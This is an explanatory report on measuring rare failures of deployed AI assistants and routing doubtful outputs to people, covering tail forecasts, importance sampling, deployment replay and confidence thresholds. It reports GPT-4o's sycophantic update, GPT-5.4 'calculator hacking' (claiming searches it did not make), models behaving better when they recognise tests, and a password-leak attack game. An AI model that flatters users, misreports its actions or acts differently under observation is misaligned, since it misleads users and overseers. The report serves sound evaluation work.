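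The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), against 2.4 (a factor of 250) for the baseline. Of the method's forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average to bring the average error to 1.7. The paper's introduction puts 86% within a factor of ten, but that covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the baseline's were too low 72% of the time. This matters because an operator who gets too low a figure will feel safer than it is.

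These errors look worse than they would be in practice because the target was one exact sentence, which even a careless model rarely produces word for word. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained the key information, and the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were also right three times out of four about when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In the main experiment, increasing the trial from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude.

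### A kind of case missing from the trial

The insurer's actual assistant fails on every claim from an heir, and these make up 1 claim in 2,000. A trial of 1,000 claims has a 61% chance of including none of them. If it has none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary claims, and the line through them predicts half a failure a month when there will be 50. The rule of three would still be correct, because 50 is below its ceiling of 300. Both methods need a random sample of live traffic, but the forecast also assumes that the riskiest live cases are more extreme versions of cases in the trial. Most of its extra precision comes from that assumption.

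Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast's error into parts. Chance variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail, where the points do not follow a straight line, can push it either way. A rare kind of input that appears in live operation but not in the trial always pushes it down, with no limit on how far.

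They also tested the method on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted a reply as bad behaviour if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low.

A better forecasting formula would not fix this. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a model's behavior on common inputs may reveal almost nothing about its behavior on rare ones. In that case, nobody can predict the scores on rare inputs from the common inputs alone. The remaining options are to include the rare inputs in the trial or to change the model.

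### Importance sampling

Importance sampling puts more failure-prone cases into the trial and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose the insurer is suspicious of claims where the payee's name differs from the policyholder's. These are 1% of all claims and include every heir's claim, so the assistant fails on 5% of them. A random trial of 1,000 claims would contain about ten from this group and, on average, 0.5 failures. The insurer instead draws 500 claims from the suspect group and 500 from the rest.

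Suspect claims are now 50 times as common in the trial as in live operation, so each failure among them counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The insurer should see about 25 failures, which count as 0.5, and 0.5 in 1,000 is 0.05%, the true rate. In general, with N cases,

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ fᵢ · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if case xᵢ failed and 0 if it did not, P is how often such a case occurs in live operation, and Q is how often the tester draws it. The margin of error here is about 0.02 percentage points either way. A purely random trial would need some 53,000 claims to do as well.

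The insurer learns a lot about the group of claims it was worried about, but less about the rest. Each of the other 500 claims counts almost double in the estimate, so a single failure among them would raise it from 0.05% to about 0.25%. If none fails, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate among unsuspected claims, twice the bound after 1,000 random ones.

A tester may draw too few cases from a region where real failures occur, and the few that turn up then carry such large weights that the estimate becomes unreliable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. The estimate can also fail without warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that a search for inputs that trigger the rarest failures often finds none, which makes the estimated rate zero.

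An algorithm can find the suspect group automatically. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used one that starts with random cases, draws more cases like the ones that failed, and repeats this ten times. They tested it on school mathematics problems with blanks for the names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. The failures were highly concentrated. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came from versions containing the fraction 2/7.

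At best, the algorithm cut the number of runs 156-fold. For about half the combinations of model and problem, the reduction was less than fivefold, and for one there was none. Kim and colleagues took the majority answer from up to 24 runs, which removes random slips and leaves the repeatable errors, and they expect smaller reductions on single answers. The method depends on failures clustering, so it would help little with an assistant whose failures are spread over 1,000 unrelated kinds of claim.

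The same idea works on a model's answers to a single query. Measuring a p of 1 in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands of runs, which would make the trial that Jones and colleagues propose very expensive. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An insurer that rents a model over the internet can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internals. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and shift effort towards half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, but they too read the model's internal activity to identify those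 answers.

Under-coverage affects answers as well as inputs. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method that mixes a model with an unsafe version of it. A commenter on the post gave an example. Suppose the unsafe version calls people "numbskull", while the original would very occasionally call them "buffoon". Mixing in more of the unsafe version makes "numbskull" more frequent but not "buffoon", so the estimate misses the insult that users would actually receive.

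Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous, even in a test. This objection applies to an AI agent with access to real systems, but hardly to an insurer whose test payments are never sent.

### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight-line forecast works better on it. They repeatedly split a large pool of inputs at random into a small set, which represents the trial, and a large set, which represents live operation. They use the small set to forecast the large set's highest scores, then fine-tune the model (train it further) to reduce the forecast's error.

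A model can become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved, but the model's highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any training signal that would raise a risk score.

The researchers tested it on a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A trial of 44 prompts had roughly an 87% chance of containing none, while a live set of 891 nearly always had at least one. The researchers had built in the heirs' claim problem on purpose. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the error itself shrank nearly eightfold. Ordinary safety training, which simply lowers the risk scores, cut the squared error by a factor of less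 than 6, though both methods made leaks far less likely.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to get better at the maze cut it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also applied a simple correction to both forecasts, the new method cut the error by a factor of 52 and ordinary training by a factor of 26. On the toxic WildChat messages, the researchers used a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible. It cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of messages.

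For an operator, the main limitation is that the training set must already contain the rare kinds of case. Schwarzer and Niekum tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, on new examples of the kinds they had trained on. An insurer with enough heirs' claims to train on would already know about them. The method looks more useful to a developer with a large stock of past cases and many customers, each of whom can run only a short trial.

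### When live inputs differ from trial inputs

Jones and colleagues assume that trial and live queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the trial prompts only from the mildest type and the live prompts from the other types, and the squared forecast error more than quadrupled.

Even small differences in wording can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase each harmful request 25 times, with no attempt at trickery. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully with the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rephrasing. They also found that scores from 30% of the rephrased requests predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well. This was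 an easy test, though, because almost every request in the larger group was closely related to one in the smaller group.

In August 2025, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September. On August 29, a routine change in how the company balanced traffic between servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. Two other faults appeared in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and early releases to a small "canary" group did not catch the problems.

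Rarity was part of the reason. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, and the routing error halves its accuracy on the 0.8% of requests that it affects. The overall score falls by 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by 1.3. But 0.8% is not rare compared with the insurer's problem. A random 500 live requests would have included about four misrouted ones, and the chance of including none is below 2%. Someone would also have had to recognise the bad answers. Anthropic says it missed the problems because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. One of the faults depended on what else the machine was running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A trial therefore has to match the live servers as well as the live questions. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its production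 systems.

A trial can also miss a failure that isn't rare if it doesn't measure it. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in offline tests and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare how they respond. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the positive signals from users. It began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started.

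A bigger A/B test of the GPT-4o update would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable reply, and the thumbs-up ratings that counted in the update's favour were also among the signals OpenAI had used to train it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A forecast of the kind Jones and colleagues make would not have helped, because someone must first decide which behaviour to score.

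### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI makes a trial resemble live operation by building it from real conversations. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grading model checks real conversations to test the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

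OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. That compares well with the extrapolation method's errors, but the task was easier because these failures were common enough to count. Assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one was a strong baseline. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than this baseline on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better on average. It helped more where rates had changed, coming closer on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

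Replay also deals with the problem that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in live use, which doesn't arise with the insurer's paper claims. When asked to tell real conversations from tests, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 99% of conventional tests.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between their replay software and the live service, so the model's surroundings again mattered more than the questions. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.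 Surroundings are hardest to copy for agents that edit files or call other systems, because it is risky to let an untested model do that for real. For coding agents, the researchers had a second model imitate the responses of those systems. When the second model could draw on the original files and records, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

Replay can miss failures that are rare relative to the number of conversations replayed. OpenAI reports a limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages in its experiments. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest adding importance sampling to find rarer failures, but that again requires knowing roughly where to look.

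Of all these methods, replay probably gives the insurer the most benefit for the effort. A month of old claims contains about 50 from heirs, and the archive records whom the clerks paid. A program could run the assistant on all 100,000 claims and list each one where it would have paid someone different. Staff would only have to read the list. Some of the differences would be clerks' mistakes, but the list would have exposed the fault that the trial of 500 missed.

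An archive contains only what people sent to the old system. Williams and colleagues warn that new tools, world events and seasonal changes can shift what users ask. When they replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI also notes that people who volunteer their chats for a public collection may leave out the sensitive ones. The method also regenerates only one reply, so it does not show how a person would react. If claimants learn that the new assistant pays within minutes and asks few questions, some will send it claims they would never have sent to a clerk.

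## How a confidence threshold decides which cases go to a person

An archive can't contain claims that nobody has sent yet, so the insurer also needs a rule for deciding which outputs a person should see first during live operation. Usually, an output takes effect if its confidence score s is at least a threshold t set by the operator, and otherwise goes to a reviewer. Moving t changes how many cases people see, while the assistant handles each case the same way.

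### Weighing a review against an error

Suppose a review costs c, an error that takes effect costs L, and a particular output has a chance u of being wrong. Letting it through costs u·L on average. If reviewers correct every error they see, escalating it costs c. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

u·L > c, or u > c/L

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who developed it for machines that read printed characters. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, the insurer should escalate any claim with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. The threshold is therefore 98%, provided that a score of 98% means a 98% chance of being right.

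Reviewers miss some errors. With a catch rate of r, a reviewed case costs c + u·(1 − r)·L on average, and the rule becomes

u > c/(r·L)

If reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, the cut-off rises from 2% to 2.5%, so the threshold falls to 97.5%. If they catch only 20%, the cut-off is 10%. Worse reviewers should see fewer cases because a review that rarely corrects anything is rarely worth $2. Reviewers can also spoil correct outputs. If they catch 80% of errors but spoil 1% of the correct outputs they see, the cut-off is about 3.7%.

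At these prices, the insurer in the running example loses money on reviews. It escalates 10,000 claims a month, of which only 30 are wrong, and spends $20,000 on reviews to prevent 24 errors that would have cost $2,400 at $100 each. The reviews save money only if an error costs more than about $830, which is plausible for a death benefit that goes to the wrong person. Even then, Chow's rule might give a different threshold, because it compares the cost and benefit of each review rather than the average across all reviews.

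The cost of an error also varies between claims. If a wrong payment would lose the insurer $5,000, the cut-off with perfect reviewers is 0.04%. The assistant's average failure rate is 0.05%, so a person should see every claim of that size unless the score puts its risk of failure below the cut-off. A single threshold for all claims would send too few large claims or too many small ones to a person.

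The rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If the threshold is 98%, a claim with a 99% chance of being right is treated the same as one with a 99.99% chance. But errors in the probability cost money when they move a case across the threshold. If claims that score 99% are right only 95% of the time, the insurer saves a $2 review on each but takes on an expected loss of $5. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of output.

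Sometimes the harm of an error and the burden of a review can't be measured in the same unit, for example when the error is a wrong prescription and the review takes ten minutes of a physician's time. The operator can then set a maximum error rate and escalate as few cases as possible, or fix the share of cases escalated at what the staff can handle and aim for the fewest errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best strategy for either goal, as when a common unit exists, is to escalate cases whose chance of error is above a single threshold. If many cases tie at the threshold, the strategy may have to choose at random which of them to escalate. Ties are common with language models that state their confidence in round numbers.

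### Coverage and the accepted error rate

Each threshold gives a coverage, the share of cases that score at least t, and an accepted error rate, the share of errors among those cases. If p is the overall failure rate and e, as before, the share of failures that the system escalates, then

accepted error rate = p·(1 − e)/coverage

For the insurer, this is 0.05% × 0.4/0.9, or about 0.022%. If the scores were random, escalating 10% of claims would also escalate 10% of the failures, and the accepted error rate would stay at 0.05%. Escalation therefore helps only to the extent that e exceeds the share of cases that go to a person.

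Plotting the accepted error rate against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured several points on this curve for a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The network is right about 93.5% of the time. The last column is calculated from the other two using the formula above.

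| Coverage | Accepted error rate | Share of errors escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5% | 0% |
| 96% | 4.9% | 28% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 64% |
| 85% | 1.5% | 80% |
| 79% | 0.9% | 89% |

The 10% of pictures that the network gives up first include nearly two-thirds of its errors, and the next 11% include only another quarter. This curve is good, but the errors were common and the test pictures resembled the training pictures. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, found that when a language model was trained only to give correct answers, the error rate among its accepted answers often stayed flat or even rose at low coverage. Raising the threshold on such a model adds work for the reviewers without making the accepted answers any safer.

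### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two ways, and neither guarantees the other. It can be calibrated, so that outputs scored 90% are right nine times in ten, or it can rank well, so that right outputs score higher than wrong ones.

Suppose the assistant processes 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. It scores each correct output 60% and each wrong one 55%. The scores are badly calibrated, since outputs scored 60% are always right and outputs scored 55% are always wrong. But they rank every correct output above every wrong one, so a threshold of 58% sends exactly the 100 errors to reviewers, for $200.

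A second assistant also gets 900 right and gives every output a score of 90%. This assistant is perfectly calibrated, but because every score is the same, no threshold can separate its errors from its correct outputs. The insurer has to either review every output for $2,000 or review none and let through $10,000 of errors.

If the insurer applied Chow's threshold of 98%, it would review every claim from both assistants. With some labelled cases (cases whose right answer is known), it could find the 58% threshold for the first assistant, but labelled cases would not help with the second.

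When failures are rare, good calibration on its own is almost useless for deciding which cases to escalate. The insurer's assistant fails on one claim in 2,000, so it would be perfectly calibrated overall if it gave every claim a confidence score of 99.95%. Any threshold would then escalate either every claim or none, and could not separate the heirs' claims from the rest.

Luo and colleagues call calibration "neither sufficient nor necessary" for deciding which answers to accept, and their experiments support this. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for calibrated confidence. They trained another to reduce the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every share of answers that could be accepted. On questions that require combining several facts, the first version's stated confidence was off by 5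 percentage points on average and the second's by 24. But among the 10% of answers each version was most confident in, the first got 53.5% right and the second 66.0%.

Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfident models, rescales all the scores with one formula. As Luo and colleagues observed, this leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so it cannot improve the risk-coverage curve.

Calibration is still useful when the operator wants to apply Chow's rule directly. An insurer that holds a $50 claim and a $5,000 claim to different standards needs to know how often decisions scored at 99% are correct, which a ranking alone doesn't show. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text, on six datasets covering harmful messages, attacks on AI agents and document search. They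 assumed no person was available, so a doubtful case got a cautious default, such as blocking the message. When they set the threshold as if the scores were true probabilities, the error rate exceeded the target in about half of the settings. One model's average calibration gap was 3 percentage points on one dataset and 29 on another, so a supplier's general assurance that its scores are calibrated is weak evidence that they will be calibrated on insurance claims.

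### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The alternative is to choose the threshold on labelled cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave a procedure that keeps the accepted error rate below a target with a stated confidence, 1 − δ. Try a threshold, and count the labelled cases it accepts, n, and the errors among them, k. Then find the highest accepted error rate b that is still compatible with so few errors, by solving

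Σ C(n, j)·bʲ·(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more cases. If it is above, try a higher one. The search halves the range at each step, so 5,000 labelled cases take 13 steps.

Each extra threshold tested is another chance to get a misleadingly low error rate by luck, so the procedure divides δ by the number of steps. For the picture classifier, Geifman and El-Yaniv asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. With the resulting threshold, the classifier accepted 79% of new pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong.

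With no errors among the accepted cases, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, which is also the basis of the rule of three. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the same connection. The guarantee therefore needs as many cases as any other claim about a rare failure.

| Target for the accepted error rate | Accepted cases needed without an error, one threshold | The same, when comparing 20 thresholds |
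|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 60,000 |

These figures are for 95% confidence. At 90% coverage, the insurer would need about 3,300 labelled claims to get 3,000 accepted ones. It could also fail the test even if its threshold is good. The true error rate among accepted claims is 0.022%, well under a target of 0.1%, but there is only a 51% chance that 3,000 accepted claims contain no errors. Escalation can lower the error rate, but the insurer still needs just as much evidence to show that the rate is low.

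Comparing many candidates means each one needs more evidence to pass. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size on a picture classifier. To meet a 5% target, a combination needed 171 accepted cases without an error, instead of the 59 that would be enough if only one combination were tested. With 250 labelled pictures, the weaker scores could not meet the target at any threshold. With 1,000, one of the better scores met it and accepted 85% of the test pictures, of which only 2% were wrong. The error rate was below the 5% target because the guarantee has to allow for an unlucky sample. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids the penalty for comparing thresholds by choosing one on half of the labelled cases and testing only that one on the other half.

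Without such a bound, a threshold can miss its target as soon as it is used on new cases. Luo and colleagues looked for thresholds that would give 75% accuracy on medical exam questions. For the model with the calibration reward, the threshold accepted 21 of the 1,272 questions used to set it, and 17 of those answers were right. On new questions it accepted 18, and 13 were right, or 72%. Four errors in 21 cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 38%, so the first result was not good evidence that the error rate would stay within the 25% target.

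Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, gives a weaker guarantee from fewer cases. In its simplest use here, the operator counts the wrong outputs that would have taken effect, k, among n labelled cases. The operator then chooses the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The extra 1 stands for the next case, which the method assumes could be an error. A target of 0.1% then needs only 999 labelled cases without an accepted error. But the guarantee holds on average. If many insurers each chose a threshold this way, their error rates would average at most 0.1%, while some of them would be above it and would not know. The rate here is also a share of all cases, including those that go to a person.

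The method requires that raising the threshold never makes the measured rate worse, but the error rate among accepted cases can rise. If the system accepts 100 cases with one error, and a higher threshold removes 50 correct ones, the rate rises from 1% to 2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that the plain method can miss its target by almost any amount when this condition fails. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) corrects for this by lowering the target by a margin that reflects how much the result depends on any single labelled case. For 1,000 photographs and a target of 10%, the estimated margin was 0.6 percentage points. That is small relative to 10%, but the same margin would be six times a target of 0.1%.

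All these guarantees cover only the overall error rate, so the rate within a group of cases can be far above the target. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a standard threshold for a 10% error rate on multiple-choice questions and then moderately changed the mix of question types. The error rate within a group exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials. They propose a separate threshold for each group, but a group with too few labelled cases can't qualify for one even with no errors. The insurer's assistant gets every accepted heir's claim wrong and still meets a 0.1% target overall. To guarantee even a 5% error rate on heirs' claims alone, the insurer would need 59 that the assistant accepted and got right. It would find the fault on the first one it checked, but it would have to know to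 treat heirs' claims as a separate group.

### Where the confidence scores come from

The guarantees hold for any confidence score, but with a poor score the system can accept few cases without a person. Operators of language models can get scores from several sources.

The confidence score that takes the least computation uses the model's own token probabilities. A program can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, or average them so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. Either way, a low score may mean only that there were many ways to word the same answer. Some suppliers don't reveal these probabilities.

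Self-verification adds a second step in which the model judges whether its own answer was correct. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) compared this method with both kinds of token probability on five small open models. The self-verification score was the probability the model gave to "True" rather than "False". One test used hard school science questions, and the other used questions that invite popular misconceptions. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than a coin toss.

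| Model | Science: average token probability | Science: whole answer | Science: self-check | Misconceptions: average token probability | Misconceptions: whole answer | Misconceptions: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
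| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

On the science questions, the self-check ranked answers best for three of the five models. With Qwen-7B and a limit of 10% on the accepted error rate, it allowed 46% coverage, against 33% for the probability of the whole answer and under 1% for the average. On the misconceptions, it did worse than the probability of the whole answer for every model. TinyLlama's self-check tended to favour its wrong answers, so escalating the low scores would have been worse than escalating at random. The wording of the check mattered too. Asking Qwen-1.5B to audit the answer raised its figure on the misconceptions from 0.55 to 0.62. (The comparison with the whole-answer score is slightly uneven, because that method sometimes picks a different answer.)

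Phalod tentatively suggests that a model's self-check may catch shaky reasoning but miss a false statement the model repeats fluently. If so, that is a problem for heirs' claims, because an assistant that has the wrong rule about who inherits will probably use the same rule to check its work. The models tested are far weaker than current ones, and multiple-choice questions are easier to score than letters or payments. Still, the results are a good reason to test a self-check on the operator's own cases before relying on it.

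A larger model can do the checking instead. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe a chain in which a small model answers first, a large one takes over doubtful cases, and a person takes those that remain doubtful. Judging the small model's answer takes the large one much less computation than writing a long answer. They calibrate the scores on 100 labelled cases and set the thresholds using a combined penalty for errors, computation and escalations, which extends Chow's rule to a system with a middle step. The thresholds then adjust as people supply correct answers. People supply those answers only for escalated cases, so the system gets no correction from a confident error unless someone also checks cases it accepted.

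Agreement between repeated answers is another signal. The insurer could run each claim ten times and escalate it unless the assistant names the same payee at least nine times. This catches random slips but not repeatable mistakes, since an assistant that always pays the wrong heir will name that heir all ten times. Using several different models should help, but less than one might hope. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. Errors were highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies.

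The model can also state its confidence as a number. How informative that number is depends heavily on training. Luo and colleagues compared three versions of a model on questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. After training for correctness alone, the average stated confidence was 1.00 on right answers and 0.98 on wrong ones. With the reward for calibration, the averages were 0.45 and 0.39. With the reward for ranking, they were 0.89 and 0.52. A stated confidence of 98% can therefore be nearly meaningless from one model even if it is quite informative from another with the same underlying ability.

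Finally, the operator can train a separate predictor on past cases. Messoudi and Mansar fitted a simple statistical model to each dataset, using up to 2,000 labelled examples and a language model's internal representation of the text. The statistical model predicted the right decision rather than whether another model had erred, but an operator could train an error predictor the same way. On programming questions, its average calibration gap was 3 percentage points, compared with 12 for OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, but GPT-6-Luna ranked the cases better, scoring 0.82 to the statistical model's 0.75 on the measure in the table above. Messoudi and Mansar also trained a small 0.8-billion-parameter model for 37 minutes on about 10,000 examples. This raised its score for ranking safe and unsafe agent sessions from 0.46, slightly worse than chance, to 0.94.

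An error predictor has to be trained on examples of errors. Gogulapati combined several scores into one predictor using 1,000 pictures, 76 of which the classifier had got wrong. (Adding a measure of how unusual each picture was for the network made the predictor worse.) At a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, the insurer would have to label about 152,000 claims to collect 76 errors. In this example, all of those errors would be heirs' claims, so by then the insurer would hardly need a predictor to identify the claims likely to fail.

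### Fixed rules and refusals

A fixed rule sends every case of a specified kind to a person, whatever its confidence score. Once the insurer knows about heirs' claims, a rule that escalates all of them costs $100 a month in reviews and sends all 50 failures to a person. The confidence threshold sends only 30 of them and takes 10,000 reviews to do it. A fixed rule works even when the assistant is confidently wrong, but someone has to have thought of that kind of case first. The software also has to recognise the case from the form, so the rule may miss an heir who enters the policyholder's name by mistake. A confidence threshold doesn't require a list of known problems, so it has some chance of catching a kind of claim that nobody anticipated. Most operators will want fixed rules for known problems and large payments, and a threshold for everything else.

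A language model may also refuse, replying that it can't help with a claim because its training discourages legal advice, because the file mentions violence, or because it lacks information. The operator doesn't set the point at which the model refuses and usually can't move it, so there is no risk-coverage curve on which to choose a threshold. Unless the insurer's software recognises the refusal and passes the file to a person, the claimant receives only the model's reply and isn't paid. The claim then counts towards coverage because no one reviewed it, and it is also an error if the claimant was entitled to payment.

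## Measured results of confidence-based escalation

In the running example, the insurer's assistant escalates 10% of all claims, and these are assumed to include 60% of its failures. Researchers have measured how well real systems do in medical audits, content moderation and breast screening. The AI systems in the audits and in moderation were wrong in roughly one in three to one in six cases, so those results concern common errors. Breast screening is the closest of the three to the insurer's problem, because cancers are rare among the women who attend. But in both of the large screening studies, a radiologist still looked at every image.

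### Auditing patient records

*READY or Not*, a paper from Scale AI, tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about hospital patients. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the right blood tests in the record, apply the clinical standard, and answer yes, no, or one of two versions of "cannot be determined". It also states its confidence as a percentage, and answers with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician.

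The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the development half, they calculated how reliable the agent and the reviewers would be together at each possible threshold:

reliability = coverage × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The target was 76% reliability. For each agent, they chose the threshold that needed the least review while reaching 81% on the development half. The extra five points allowed for luck in picking the best of many thresholds. They then froze the threshold and applied it to the other 375 cases. The agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability in those cases was at least 76%. An agent that failed could not be retested on the same cases with an adjusted threshold.

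Across all 16 agents and 31 targets, 95% of the thresholds passed with the margin, and only 46% would have passed without it. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% on the held-out half with 10.9% of its audits under review, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers would not have changed this result, because the agent accepted so many audits without review.

The main comparison is between two agents with nearly the same accuracy on the development half.

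| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, development half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one | 68% | 60% |
| Share sent to review, held-out half | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Reliability with reviewers, held-out half | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Errors among accepted audits, held-out half | 43 of 264 | 50 of 228 |

Both agents needed to gain a little over eight percentage points to reach 81% accuracy. The calculation assumes that any audit a clinician reviews has a 90% chance of ending up right. If the agents had picked audits for review at random, each review would have raised the chance of a right answer from about 73% to 90%, so either agent would have had to send about 48% of its audits to a clinician. Reviewing a wrong audit raises expected accuracy far more than that, while reviewing a right one slightly lowers it. An agent therefore needs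 fewer reviews if it gives its errors lower confidence scores, which Sonnet 5 did better than GPT-5.4.

No clinician reviewed cases in this study, so the size of the gap depends on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. With perfect reviewers, the two agents would need review of 25.6% and 27.2% of cases. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, they would need 41.6% and 68.8%, and nine of the 16 agents could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. *READY or Not* also applies its assumed 90% reviewer accuracy equally to every case, although it acknowledges that the cases an agent escalates may be harder for people too.

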